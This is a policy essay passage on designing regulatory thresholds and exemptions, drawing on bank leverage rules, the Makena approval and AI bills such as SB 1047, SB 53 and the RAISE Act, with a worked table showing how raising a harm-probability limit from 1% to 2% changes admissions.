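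Exemptions need expiry dates, because otherwise someone has to fight to end them. In April 2020 US regulators let large banks leave government bonds and central bank reserves out of the leverage ratio for one year. Banks asked for more time, but the regulators let the exemption lapse on schedule. The FDA found it harder to withdraw Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth that won accelerated approval in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the approval had no end date, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. If the approval had been set to lapse without evidence of benefit, the burden of proof would have been on the company.

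Scheduled updates protect against drift as long as somebody has to act on them. California's yearly review and the one New York starts in 2028 both end in recommendations, which legislators may ignore. SB 1047 was better designed because it let an agency change the threshold and set a default in case the agency did nothing. A default could even lower the compute threshold automatically, for example by halving it every year unless the regulator published evidence for keeping it.

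Officials need a power to suspend access because some dangers appear only after access is granted. Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act gives the state a clear way to halt a release, since both rely on fines. The federal government's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went too far, halting access for everyone without a published test. A better power would let an official immediately suspend one model or one group of users for two weeks, on written grounds. Someone who had no part in that decision would have to approve any extension.

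### Counting the decisions that would change

Before changing a threshold, a regulator can apply the new one to past applications and see which decisions it would reverse. Suppose a regulator has judged eight applicants against a 1% threshold, and a trade association proposes raising it to 2%. The last two columns give the value of admitting each newly eligible applicant, compared with refusing it.

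| Applicant | Probability of harm | Limit of 1% | Limit of 2% | Value if *L* = 99 × *B* | Value if *L* = 49 × *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | Admit | Admit | | |
| B | 0.6% | Admit | Admit | | |
| C | 0.9% | Admit | Admit | | |
| D | 1.2% | Refuse | Admit | −0.20 × *B* | +0.40 × *B* |
| E | 1.4% | Refuse | Admit | −0.40 × *B* | +0.30 × *B* |
| F | 1.7% | Refuse | Admit | −0.70 × *B* | +0.15 × *B* |
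| G | 1.9% | Refuse | Admit | −0.90 × *B* | +0.05 × *B* |
| H | 3.0% | Refuse | Refuse | | |

Doubling the limit more than doubles the number of successful applicants, from three to seven. If a harmful admission is still 99 times as bad as a safe one is good, the four additional admissions produce a net loss of 2.2 × *B*. If new evidence shows that a harmful admission is only half as bad as that, they produce a net gain of 0.9 × *B*. The trade association's case therefore depends entirely on whether it has such evidence.

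The list can also show whom a proposed threshold was chosen to benefit. If G is the association's largest member, the regulator should ask why the proposal is 2% rather than 1.8%, since a 1.8% threshold would keep nearly all the benefit in the last column and exclude G.

Such a count can become outdated as applicants change. At the end of 2017, just before Congress raised the limit for banks, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had about $51 billion of assets, which made it one of the smallest banks that the new limit would release. Four years later it was four times the size and still below the new limit of $250 billion. A regulator should therefore repeat the count every year and review any applicant that has grown much larger since the rule changed.
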